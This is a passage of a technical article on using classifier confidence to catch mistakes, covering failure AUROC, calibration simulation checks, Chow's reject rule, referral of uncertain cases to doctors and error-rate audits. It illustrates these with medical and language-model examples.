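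When the distributions overlap in only one predicted class, it is usually the rarer one. In the invented test of 1,000 patients, the average confidence of correct and mistaken predictions differed by 0.02 among positive predictions and 0.08 among negative ones. A harmless condition that looks like the disease on a scan could explain the smaller gap, because false alarms would then resemble true ones in every feature the model uses. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives another reason to examine each class separately. It finds that estimates of a model's accuracy based on its confidence can be far off for minority classes, which are common in medical images.

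### A simulation check

A tester can find out how much overlap to expect if the probabilities are exactly right:

1. Keep each test case's $p$ and predicted class as they are.
2. Draw an artificial label for each case, "ill" with probability $p$ and "healthy" otherwise.
3. Sort the cases into the four outcomes using the artificial labels.
4. Compute the failure AUROC and count the mistakes, separately for positive and negative predictions.
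5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
6. Compare this range with the values from the real labels.

*Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes this procedure for measures such as ECE and the Brier score, and nothing prevents its use with failure AUROC.

Suppose a model makes 200 positive predictions, half with $p = 0.6$ and half with $p = 0.9$. If these probabilities are right, about 40 predictions in the first half and 10 in the second will be wrong. The simulated failure AUROCs then average 0.70, and 95% of them lie between about 0.63 and 0.77. An observed value of 0.66 would be no cause for concern, because correct probabilities would produce about that much overlap. Now suppose 25 predictions are wrong in each half. The overall accuracy is still 75%, which equals the average confidence, but the failure AUROC is 0.50,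 well below the range. The probabilities are therefore wrong, and they don't help find mistakes, because predictions made at 0.9 are wrong just as often as those made at 0.6.

A value above the range also indicates miscalibration, but this kind is less harmful here because the mistakes are easier to find than the probabilities imply.

Medical statisticians use the same idea to judge how well predicted risks separate patients who die from those who survive. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested a model of death within six months of a brain injury on 14 studies. They drew artificial outcomes from the predicted risks to find the AUROC that the model should have had in each study. Three of the results were:

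| Study | Observed AUROC | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The first two observed values are almost equal but have different causes. In SLIN, the patients' predicted risks were more alike than in the trial used to build the model, so even correct risks would have separated the patients poorly. In HIT II, the risks varied more and should have separated the patients much better than they did, so the model's risks were wrong for that group. These AUROCs measure how well predicted risks separate patients with different outcomes, but the same reasoning applies to how well predicted probabilities separate correct from mistaken classifications.

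The formula for the failure AUROC of a calibrated classifier gives nearly the same value as the centre of the simulated range. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar formula for the ordinary AUROC. Simulation is still needed to find the range, which shows how far chance alone could move the result.

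The check assumes that the reference labels are correct and the cases independent, so each patient should contribute only one scan.

Some testers also redraw the cases with replacement in each repetition, a variant that *T-Cal* (2022) compares with redrawing only the labels. Keeping the cases fixed is safer. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) cites experiments with ten classes in which tests that redrew the cases rejected calibrated models too often. With the cases fixed, if the assumptions hold and the probabilities are right, the real labels are one more draw from the same process as the redrawn labels, so the observed value should fall below the range only about 2.5% of the time.

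Failure AUROC alone can miss serious miscalibration. Suppose half of 200 positive predictions have $p = 0.9$ and half have $p = 0.99$, but both groups are wrong three times as often as their probabilities imply. There are then 33 mistakes instead of the expected 11, but the model still passes because the observed failure AUROC is 0.75 and the simulated values average 0.72. Step 4 therefore includes a count of the mistakes. One can also calculate the expected counts directly, as *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) does. The expected number of false positives is the sum of $1 - p$ over the positive predictions, and the expected number of false negatives is the sum of $p$ over the negative ones.

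A useless classifier can also pass the check. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, prove that a classifier is calibrated if it outputs the true frequency of each class given some summary of the input, however crude. In one of their examples, two classes are equally common, and the only measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for one class and 1 for the other. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated, and its simulated and observed failure AUROCs are both 0.5. The best possible classifier is also calibrated, but its accuracy works out to 84% and its failure AUROC to 0.80. Passing the check therefore means that the classifier's probabilities explain the overlap, but another model might still separate mistakes from correct classifications better.

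With a Bayesian neural network, one can instead draw one set of weights per repetition and generate all the labels from that network's probabilities. This usually widens the range, because changing the weights changes the probabilities for many patients at once. If the observed value is below the first range but inside this one, the posterior already includes networks under which such poor separation would be unsurprising.

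### Finding the cause

The simulation check narrows down the causes. Overlapping classes, a missing feature and nearly constant probabilities are all compatible with passing it, while wrong labels, misleading features and distribution shift often lead to failure. The table gives the typical sign of each cause and a way to check for it:

| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Middling confidences with little posterior spread | Have several experts label the same cases independently |
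| Missing feature | The same | Test whether information the model didn't have predicts its mistakes |
| Wrong reference labels | Very confident mistakes with nothing obvious in common | Relabel confident cases without showing the model's output |
| Misleading feature | Confident mistakes mostly of one kind | Remove the suspected feature from the input and see whether $p$ changes |
| Distribution shift | Better separation on data like the training data | Train a model to tell the old inputs from the new ones |
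| Saturated or nearly constant probabilities | Many tied confidences | Count the distinct values and recompute them in 64 bits |
| Too few mistakes | A wide simulated range | Label more cases |

Overlapping classes and a missing feature look the same in the model's output because both leave it with patients it can't tell apart. One can distinguish them by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes from further information, such as a blood test or the type of scanner. If the second model predicts mistakes better than the first model's confidence alone, the added information is useful, and the first model either lacks it or fails to use it. If it does no better, the result applies only to the information the second model was given.

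The second model that Rabanser and Papernot trained used the classifier's own internal features, so it could detect unused information but not missing measurements. Its advantage over the classifier's confidence barely grew during training on CIFAR-10. On photographs of 196 types of car, the advantage grew for every method except the deep ensemble. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a classifier is "effectively oracle-optimal" when the second model can't improve on its confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because a measurement absent from both models could still reveal many of the mistakes.

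Even a small share of wrong labels can hide good separation. Suppose a classifier makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 predictions, with a true failure AUROC of 0.90, and 2% of the labels are wrong at random. About 19 correct predictions then count as mistakes. Their confidences are typical of correct predictions, so the measured failure AUROC drops to 0.79. The relabelling should include confident predictions that the original labels count as correct. If doctors recheck only the apparent mistakes, they will miss the label errors that made the model look better.

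For distribution shift, Nieboer and colleagues recommend a model that predicts whether a patient comes from the original data or the new data. If it can't do better than chance, the inputs are probably similar. The relation between inputs and disease may still have changed, for example after a new vaccine, and detecting this requires newly labelled cases. A model may also easily distinguish two hospitals' scans by a harmless difference in brightness, so one should check whether mistakes are more common, at the same confidence, among the cases that look most unlike the training data.

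### The error budget

Rabanser and Papernot try to bring several of these causes into one formula. They start from an ideal ranking that puts every correct prediction above every mistake. If a classifier is 80% accurate, this ideal makes no errors up to 80% coverage, and its accuracy then falls to 89% at 90% coverage. The gap at a given coverage is the accuracy of the ideal ranking minus the classifier's accuracy on the predictions it accepts. Averaged over all coverages, it equals excess AURC. They give an upper bound on the gap at each coverage $c$:

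$$\Delta(c) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

- Bayes noise is the average chance, among accepted cases, that even the best possible prediction is wrong.
- The approximation term represents the limits of the model, compared with the best possible decision rule.
- The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting cases other than those most likely to be right.
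- The statistical term covers sampling error and shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases.
- The last term covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

Because this is an upper bound, the terms can add up to much more than the gap, so one can't use them to calculate what share of the overlap comes from noise, for example. Rabanser and Papernot also note that a better estimate of the class probabilities tends to reduce both the approximation and ranking terms, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to one cause.

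The printed formula for the approximation term also has a mistake. The term is the average of $|\eta_h - \eta|$, where $\eta$ is the true probability that a patient is ill and $\eta_h$ is the probability that the prediction is right. If the classifier predicts that a patient is ill, $\eta_h = \eta$, so the difference is zero however bad the prediction is. If it predicts "healthy", $\eta_h = 1 - \eta$ and the difference is $|1 - 2\eta|$. For a patient with a 5% chance of being ill, "healthy" is the best prediction, but the difference is 0.9.

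The bound can fail as a result. Suppose every patient has a 10% chance of being ill and the classifier calls them all ill. At 10% coverage, the ideal ranking has an accuracy of 1 and the classifier has an accuracy of 0.1, so the gap is 0.9. But Bayes noise is only 0.1, and the approximation and ranking terms are zero.

We can repair the term by replacing it with the accuracy lost relative to the best rule. Bayes noise and the new term then add up to exactly the error rate among accepted predictions. The gap can't exceed that error rate, so the bound holds even without the ranking term, which is the term most directly related to separation. The budget is therefore more useful for listing causes to investigate than for measuring their contributions.

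Rabanser and Papernot varied the causes one at a time, which is more informative because it shows the effect of each. They used the same type of toy problem as Haußmann and colleagues, two interlocking crescents of points. When they added noise that made the crescents overlap, accuracy fell across the range of coverage. The gap was also larger for logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, than for a small neural network. Moving, rotating or slanting the test points widened it too.

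The experiments on real photographs used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, and compared sets of images with different levels of label disagreement. Accuracy at a given coverage was lower for the noisier sets. This fits the idea that ambiguous images limit separation, but images that people disagree about may also be blurred or unusual, so the comparison doesn't isolate label noise as well as the crescents do. Accuracy also varied with noise and model size. Excess AURC depends on accuracy even when confidence is useless, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that confidence ranks the predictions less well.

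### Do confident errors cluster?

Even if the two distributions overlap, the most dangerous mistakes might have something else in common. In *FALCON-Discover*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) looked for such patterns in seven public two-class datasets, using non-Bayesian models. They defined a confident error as a wrong prediction made with confidence of at least 0.9. To find these errors, they combined confidence with three other signals: how close a case is to the training data, whether its nearby training cases agree on the class, and how much the prediction changes when the case is mixed slightly with those neighbours.

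They then measured what share of the confident errors a reviewer would catch by checking the top 20% of predictions in a ranking. A random ranking would catch 20% on average. The "older methods" in this table are recalibrated confidences and an existing trust score:

| Dataset | Best older method | Best new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11% | 73% |
| Bank Marketing | 21% | 74% |
| MiniBooNE | 31% | 67% |
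| Nomao | 65% | 73% |
| Spambase | 47% | 44% |
| Phoneme | 51% | 33% |
| Magic Telescope | 8% | 22% |

On the datasets behind the first three results, a trained ranker that used only confidence and two quantities computed from it caught between 78% and 82% of the errors. The full ranker, which also used evidence about neighbours and stability, caught between 68% and 75%. The extra evidence therefore wasn't needed to find the errors, so these results are weaker evidence than they look that confident errors cluster in findable regions.

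A likely explanation is that confident errors are most common just above the 0.9 cutoff. For the calibrated classifier with evenly spread confidences, exactly a fifth of all predictions have a confidence of 0.9 or more, so reviewing that 20% would catch every confident error, even with no hidden region to discover. Ranking predictions from the most confident down caught less than 3% of the confident errors on each of the three datasets, which also suggests that few of them were at the very top. The older methods may have done badly partly because they weren't designed to target predictions just above a cutoff.

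Cenacchi and colleagues also tried an untrained, fixed formula to show that the pattern doesn't depend on a trained ranker. The formula caught 19% on Adult, no better than a random review. Nomao is better evidence for their idea, because a ranking based only on stability caught 73% there, compared with 56% for the trained ranker.

On Adult, Bank Marketing and MiniBooNE, many confident errors were in ordinary, stable areas where the model was usually right. The researchers had expected them where training data are sparse and predictions unstable. When they grouped similar predictions on Adult, one group contained 74% of the confident errors. These cases were close to the training data, with an average support score of 0.95 out of 1, and mixing them with their neighbours changed $p$ by only about 0.01. About 97% of the predictions in the group were right. The groups with the most confident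 errors on Bank Marketing and MiniBooNE had similar profiles. One would expect this pattern if the classes overlap slightly or some labels are wrong.

On Magic Telescope, the new ranking's 22% was indistinguishable from a random review's result. Phoneme had so few confident errors that the 95% interval for the difference between the new ranking and the best older method ran from −67 to +33 percentage points. Cenacchi and colleagues reasonably treat the Phoneme result as inconclusive, so it can't count as support for clustering either.

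## How far can confidence be used to catch errors?

A hospital can keep some wrong predictions from harming patients, even without knowing why they are wrong, by accepting the model's confident predictions and referring the other cases to a doctor or another test. This works only if the less confident predictions are wrong more often than the confident ones, and if the doctor or test is more accurate than the model on the referred cases.

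### When to refer a case

Let $L$ be the cost of an error and $r$ the cost of a referral, and suppose for now that the doctor is always right. A prediction with confidence $c$ is wrong with probability $1 - c$, so accepting it has an expected cost of $(1 - c)L$. Referring it costs $r$. Referral is therefore cheaper when

$$1 - c > \frac{r}{L}$$

This is Chow's rule. C. K. Chow derived the best possible trade-off between errors and rejected cases in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the hospital should refer every prediction with confidence below 0.9. With two classes, these are the patients with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact value of $p$ doesn't matter beyond which side of these thresholds it falls on. The hospital accepts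 a positive prediction whether $p$ is 0.92 or 0.99.

With the calibrated classifier and evenly spread confidences, a hospital following this rule accepts the predictions for 200 of 1,000 patients, 10 of which are wrong, and refers the other 800 patients. If an error counts as 1 and a referral as 0.1, the total loss is 10 + 80 = 90, compared with 250 if the hospital accepts every prediction.

Doctors also make mistakes. If the doctor is wrong on a share $h$ of the referred cases, a referral costs $r + hL$, and the hospital should refer only when $1 - c > r/L + h$. The value used for $h$ should be the doctor's error rate on cases where the model has low confidence, which may be much higher than the rate on ordinary cases.

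The two kinds of error usually differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a missed illness has a loss of 100, a false alarm 10 and a referral 2. If $p$ is the predicted probability of disease, predicting "healthy" has an expected loss of $100p$ and predicting "diseased" has an expected loss of $10(1 - p)$. Both exceed 2 when $p$ is between 0.02 and 0.8, so the hospital should refer those patients. It then accepts positive predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8, but negative ones only if their confidence is at least 0.98.

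Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.95 to a group of predictions, but only 80% of them are right. With a cost ratio of 0.1, the hospital accepts them, although their 20% error rate makes accepting them twice as expensive as referring them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

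If nobody can quantify the harm of an error, *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes two common alternatives. One sets a minimum accuracy for the accepted predictions and accepts as many as possible. The other sets a minimum share of predictions to accept and maximizes their accuracy. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best rule for each.

Referring the least certain 10% of cases requires only that the classifier's confidence ranks cases well, even if it isn't calibrated. This suits a clinic whose doctors have time for a fixed number of cases, but 10% may not be the right share to refer. If only 4% of those cases are misclassified and an error is ten times as bad as a referral, referring them does more harm than good.

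### The cost in correct predictions

A confidence threshold catches only mistakes with a predicted probability below it. A wrong prediction at 0.99 passes a threshold of 0.95. Raising the threshold to 0.995 would catch it, but would also send the doctor every correct prediction between 0.95 and 0.995.

Raising the confidence threshold to catch more errors quickly discards many correct predictions too. The calibrated classifier with evenly spread confidences is wrong for 25% of patients. To reduce the error rate among accepted predictions to 5%, the hospital has to accept only predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more. This discards 75% of the correct predictions, keeping 190 of 750.

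In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same argument about language models answering factual questions. They simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, with well-calibrated confidences and a failure AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At a failure AUROC of 0.85, it meant discarding about 28% of them, and this share fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above. In the studies they reviewed, failure AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

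The true cost can be much higher than 52%, because the 5% in the simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gives about 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 12% of the answers a user sees are still wrong. The distributions they used make it possible to work out the cost of getting down to 5% of the answers given:

| Source of confidences | Failure AUROC | Correct answers lost, errors at 5% of all cases | Correct answers lost, errors at 5% of accepted cases |
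|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, calibrated | 0.72 | 47% | 75% |
| Simulation by Yona and colleagues | 0.71 | 52% | about 97% |

The two rows have almost the same failure AUROC but very different values in the last column. This is because meeting a strict error target depends on the few most confident predictions, and the simulation has more mistakes among them. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of correct answers kept against errors, because an AUROC can hide how many correct answers are lost at a particular error rate.

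They also suggest giving doubtful answers with the doubt stated, so that correct answers aren't lost. In a hospital, this would mean showing the doctor every prediction with its probability. This relies on the doctor to treat a 0.6 differently from a 0.95.

### Recent tests of referral

The cervical smear ensemble that Albzour and Lam tested accepted 72.8% of the images before its first mistake, but it had a higher calibration error than the best single network (0.034 against 0.025), which makes it less suitable for Chow's rule. It also missed more abnormal cells (14 against 10), although it raised fewer false alarms (11 against 21). Without referral, the single network would be the better choice if a missed abnormality is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

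The risk–coverage curve counts both kinds of error equally, so it isn't enough to decide which model a clinic should use. Albzour and Lam call for a version that weights errors by their clinical consequences. They also warn against treating 72.8% as a tested operating point, because finding it required the labels of the same images. Nearly three quarters of those images were abnormal, whereas most smears in a screening programme are normal.

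Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, asked whether distance from the training data helps decide which predictions to refer. Despite the name, the experiments include no distribution shift. Gogulapati trained one network on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on 10,000 ordinary ones, of which it got 708 wrong. The distance score measured how far the network's internal features for an image were from the average for the predicted class. A third score combined this distance with confidence and entropy in a logistic regression. The table gives the number of mistakes among the accepted predictions:

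| Share accepted | Ranked by confidence | Ranked by distance | Ranked by all three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 70% | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 80% | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 90% | 283 | 461 | 286 |

Referring the least confident 10% of predictions caught 425 of the 708 mistakes, or 60%. The other 283 were among the 9,000 accepted predictions, an error rate of 3.1%. Adding distance to confidence lowered the failure AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88, and distance alone scored 0.82. The ranking got worse mostly among the confident predictions, where a new signal would have been most useful. A bootstrap over the test images rules out chance as the reason the combination did worse than confidence alone on this network, but the experiment used only one training run and a simple measure of distance.

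Confidence was less informative in a test of language models that check other models' answers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that output a probability for each permitted verdict. The models judged whether 9,852 texts contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a contradiction. Their average failure AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. Four of the five made between 10% and 30% of their errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more, and the fifth, GPT-6-luna, made 47%. A general-purpose model used for comparison, GPT-6-sol, made 69% of its errors at that level, so reviewing only its verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would have missed those errors.

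Liu and colleagues also tried referring a model's least certain cases to a second model. On three of the five kinds of error, referring the least certain 20% to 30% of cases raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on texts with and without the error) by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model. On logical contradictions, referring no cases worked best, because the other models did no better on the doubtful ones.

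Using confidence to choose between a model's answer and a person's may also correct few errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a language model, on questions ranging from science to spotting deceptive AI assistants. On 952 test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time and the people 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers by confidence gave 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, far too small to distinguish from chance. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing could have gained no more than about 9 percentage points.

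Xu and colleagues partly blame the model's confidence, which they describe as similarly distributed for right and wrong answers. But their plots show the two distributions clearly separating on 191 questions from eight sources, with a failure AUROC of about 0.80. On 306 questions about deception, the AUROC was about 0.50, so confidence was useless for catching errors there, even though the model got 77% of the questions right.

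The AUROC of 0.80 may overstate how well confidence separates the model's correct answers from its mistakes, though. The 191 questions were the least confident ones from each source, and the model's accuracy ranged from none of 11 test questions in one source to six of seven in another. Confidence could reach a high AUROC by indicating which source a question came from, much as pooling positive and negative predictions can inflate it.

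Referral is worthwhile only if people do better than the model on the referred questions, even when the confidence ranking is perfect. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it got 37.7% right, and the people's majority answer was right on 35.2%. These were lay people, and specialists might do much better. A hospital should measure its doctors' accuracy on the cases it plans to refer before relying on them to correct the model.

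The same study suggests hiding the model's answer from the reviewer. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it had got wrong.

### What other signals can add

An ensemble shows how much a prediction depends on chance differences between training runs. Averaging the networks' predictions can lower the confidence of mistakes that only one network makes, which is how Albzour and Lam explain their ensemble's better ranking. It doesn't help with mistakes that all the networks share. Running several networks also takes more computing, and averaging can do worse than a single pass on unfamiliar data, as dropout did in some FD-Shifts tests.

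A second model trained to predict errors, like Rabanser and Papernot's, can find some that confidence misses. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tried this on four small language models. They started with semantic entropy, which is zero if repeated answers to a question all mean the same thing. Qwen3 4B gave many trivia answers with zero entropy, some of them wrong, and no entropy threshold can separate those wrong answers from the right ones. A logistic regression that predicted correctness from the model's internal signals often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores.

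Whether entropy or the trained predictor detected errors better depended on the model. On trivia, the failure AUROC for Qwen3 4B was 0.84 with entropy and 0.89 with the predictor, but for Llama 3.2 3B it was 0.88 with entropy and 0.81 with the predictor. Combining the two usually improved on entropy alone. It also helped meet strict error-rate targets. On biomedical questions, one model's entropy thresholds gave error rates well above the targets, while the combined score gave rates closer to them.

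The second model needs labelled mistakes to learn from, and an accurate classifier makes few. Only 76 of the 1,000 images Gogulapati used to fit the combined scores were misclassified. Phillips and colleagues found that adding the predictor to semantic entropy didn't reliably bring error rates closer to their targets on a medical question set, the hardest of the three. They attribute this to the model's low accuracy on that set, which makes the predictor harder to calibrate.

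Distance from the training data seems a natural addition, because a confident prediction about a strange input deserves suspicion. Most distance methods nevertheless find mistakes less well than confidence does. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that they largely measure how clearly an input belongs to one class, which confidence already reflects. Their method, CANARY, tries to remove that shared part:

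1. Take the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before its final layer.
2. Remove the 512 directions in which these numbers vary most among correctly classified training images, since these mainly separate the classes.
3. Measure the distance from the remainder to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
4. Convert the confidence and the distance to percentiles among correctly classified validation images, so that both run from 0 (suspicious) to 1 (typical).
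5. Combine the two percentiles, $s_c$ for confidence and $s_d$ for distance, into one score:

$$S = w \ln s_c + (1 - w) \ln s_d$$

Shin and Kim set the weight $w$ on ordinary validation images, and it came out between 0.70 and 0.95, so confidence always counted for more. They then tested five image networks on shifted photographs, including blurred images, drawings and unusually difficult natural scenes. These are the average failure AUROCs for three of the networks, with an older nearest-neighbour method for comparison:

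| Network | Confidence | Older distance method | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.494 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.525 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.684 | 0.841 |

CANARY matched or beat confidence on excess AURC in 382 of 385 comparisons, and the three losses were tiny. This is good evidence that CANARY does little harm, but weaker evidence of a broad benefit, because the gains were small and 375 of the comparisons used one collection of images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The method's stated purpose is to catch confident failures, but AUROC and excess AURC measure the whole ranking. Counting the mistakes with confidence above 0.9 that CANARY moves below the acceptance threshold would test that purpose more directly.

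Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error when the input looks typical of the wrong class. Many of the confident errors that Cenacchi and colleagues found were in ordinary regions close to the training data, where a distance score would have little to detect.

### Auditing confident predictions

Any combination of these signals will therefore miss some confident errors. If doctors check only the referred cases, nobody will find these errors, and the hospital won't know how often its accepted predictions are wrong. It can estimate this rate by having doctors establish the true condition for a random sample of accepted predictions, without seeing the model's output. A targeted search for suspicious cases may find more errors per case checked, but it can't give the error rate of the rest.

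Suppose the doctors audit 300 accepted predictions and find no errors. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of this result is $(1 - e)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1 - e)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of its accepted predictions are wrong. For other sample sizes, if the audit finds no errors, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of audited cases. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 audited cases without an error.

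When an audit does find errors, one can use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate, which Gogulapati applies to accepted predictions. For $k$ errors in $n$ cases, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $k + 1$ and $n - k$. One error in 300 cases gives a bound of about 1.6%, and three errors give about 2.6%.

A 1% bound on the error rate may be less reassuring than it sounds, because it allows up to 100 errors among 10,000 accepted predictions. It can also be too weak for negative predictions about a rare disease. If one person in 200 is ill, a model that calls everyone healthy is wrong only 0.5% of the time, and an audit of 300 cases has a 22% chance of finding no errors. Hospitals should therefore audit positive and negative predictions separately and compare the error rate among the negative ones with the disease's prevalence.

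Gogulapati used the same bound to choose a threshold, looking for the rule that accepted the most predictions while keeping the upper bound on their error rate at or below 5%. With entropy as the score, the chosen rule accepted 71% of the test images when 250 labelled images were used to choose it, 81% with 500, and 85% with 1,000. In the last case, only 2.1% of the accepted predictions were wrong, so the bound was conservative.

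Part of that caution was deliberate, because Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. Testing many rules on the same cases makes it likely that one of them looks safe by luck. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of a wrong conclusion among all 315 prevents this but widens the bound. For 300 cases without an error, the bound would rise from 1% to 2.9%. A hospital that fixes its threshold before auditing new cases does not need this correction.

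### Rechecking thresholds after a shift

These bounds apply only to cases from the same population as the audited ones. Suppose a clinic where 10% of patients are ill accepts negative predictions when $p$ is at most 0.05. It then takes over patients from a specialist unit, where 30% are ill. If the disease looks the same on the scans, the odds of illness at any given $p$ are now 3.9 times as high, and a patient at $p = 0.05$ has a 17% chance of being ill. The old threshold is therefore wrong, even though $p$ ranks the patients as well as before. Referring a fixed share of patients doesn't solve this, because more of the accepted predictions would be wrong than before.

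Liu and colleagues found that the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in how overconfident their five models were, and the choice of model for 15%. When GPT-6-luna checked whether answers agreed with their source texts, at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95 fewer than half of its verdicts were right. A confidence threshold chosen using one kind of error could therefore be badly wrong for another.

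A change in the share of predictions below the threshold is an early warning that requires no labels. But a new scanner might add a mark that makes the model confidently wrong, and then that share could stay the same or fall. Detecting this requires fresh labels, so the clinic should repeat the audit whenever its patients, equipment or diagnostic criteria change. The 300 cases it audited before the new scanner arrived can't be counted towards the new bound.
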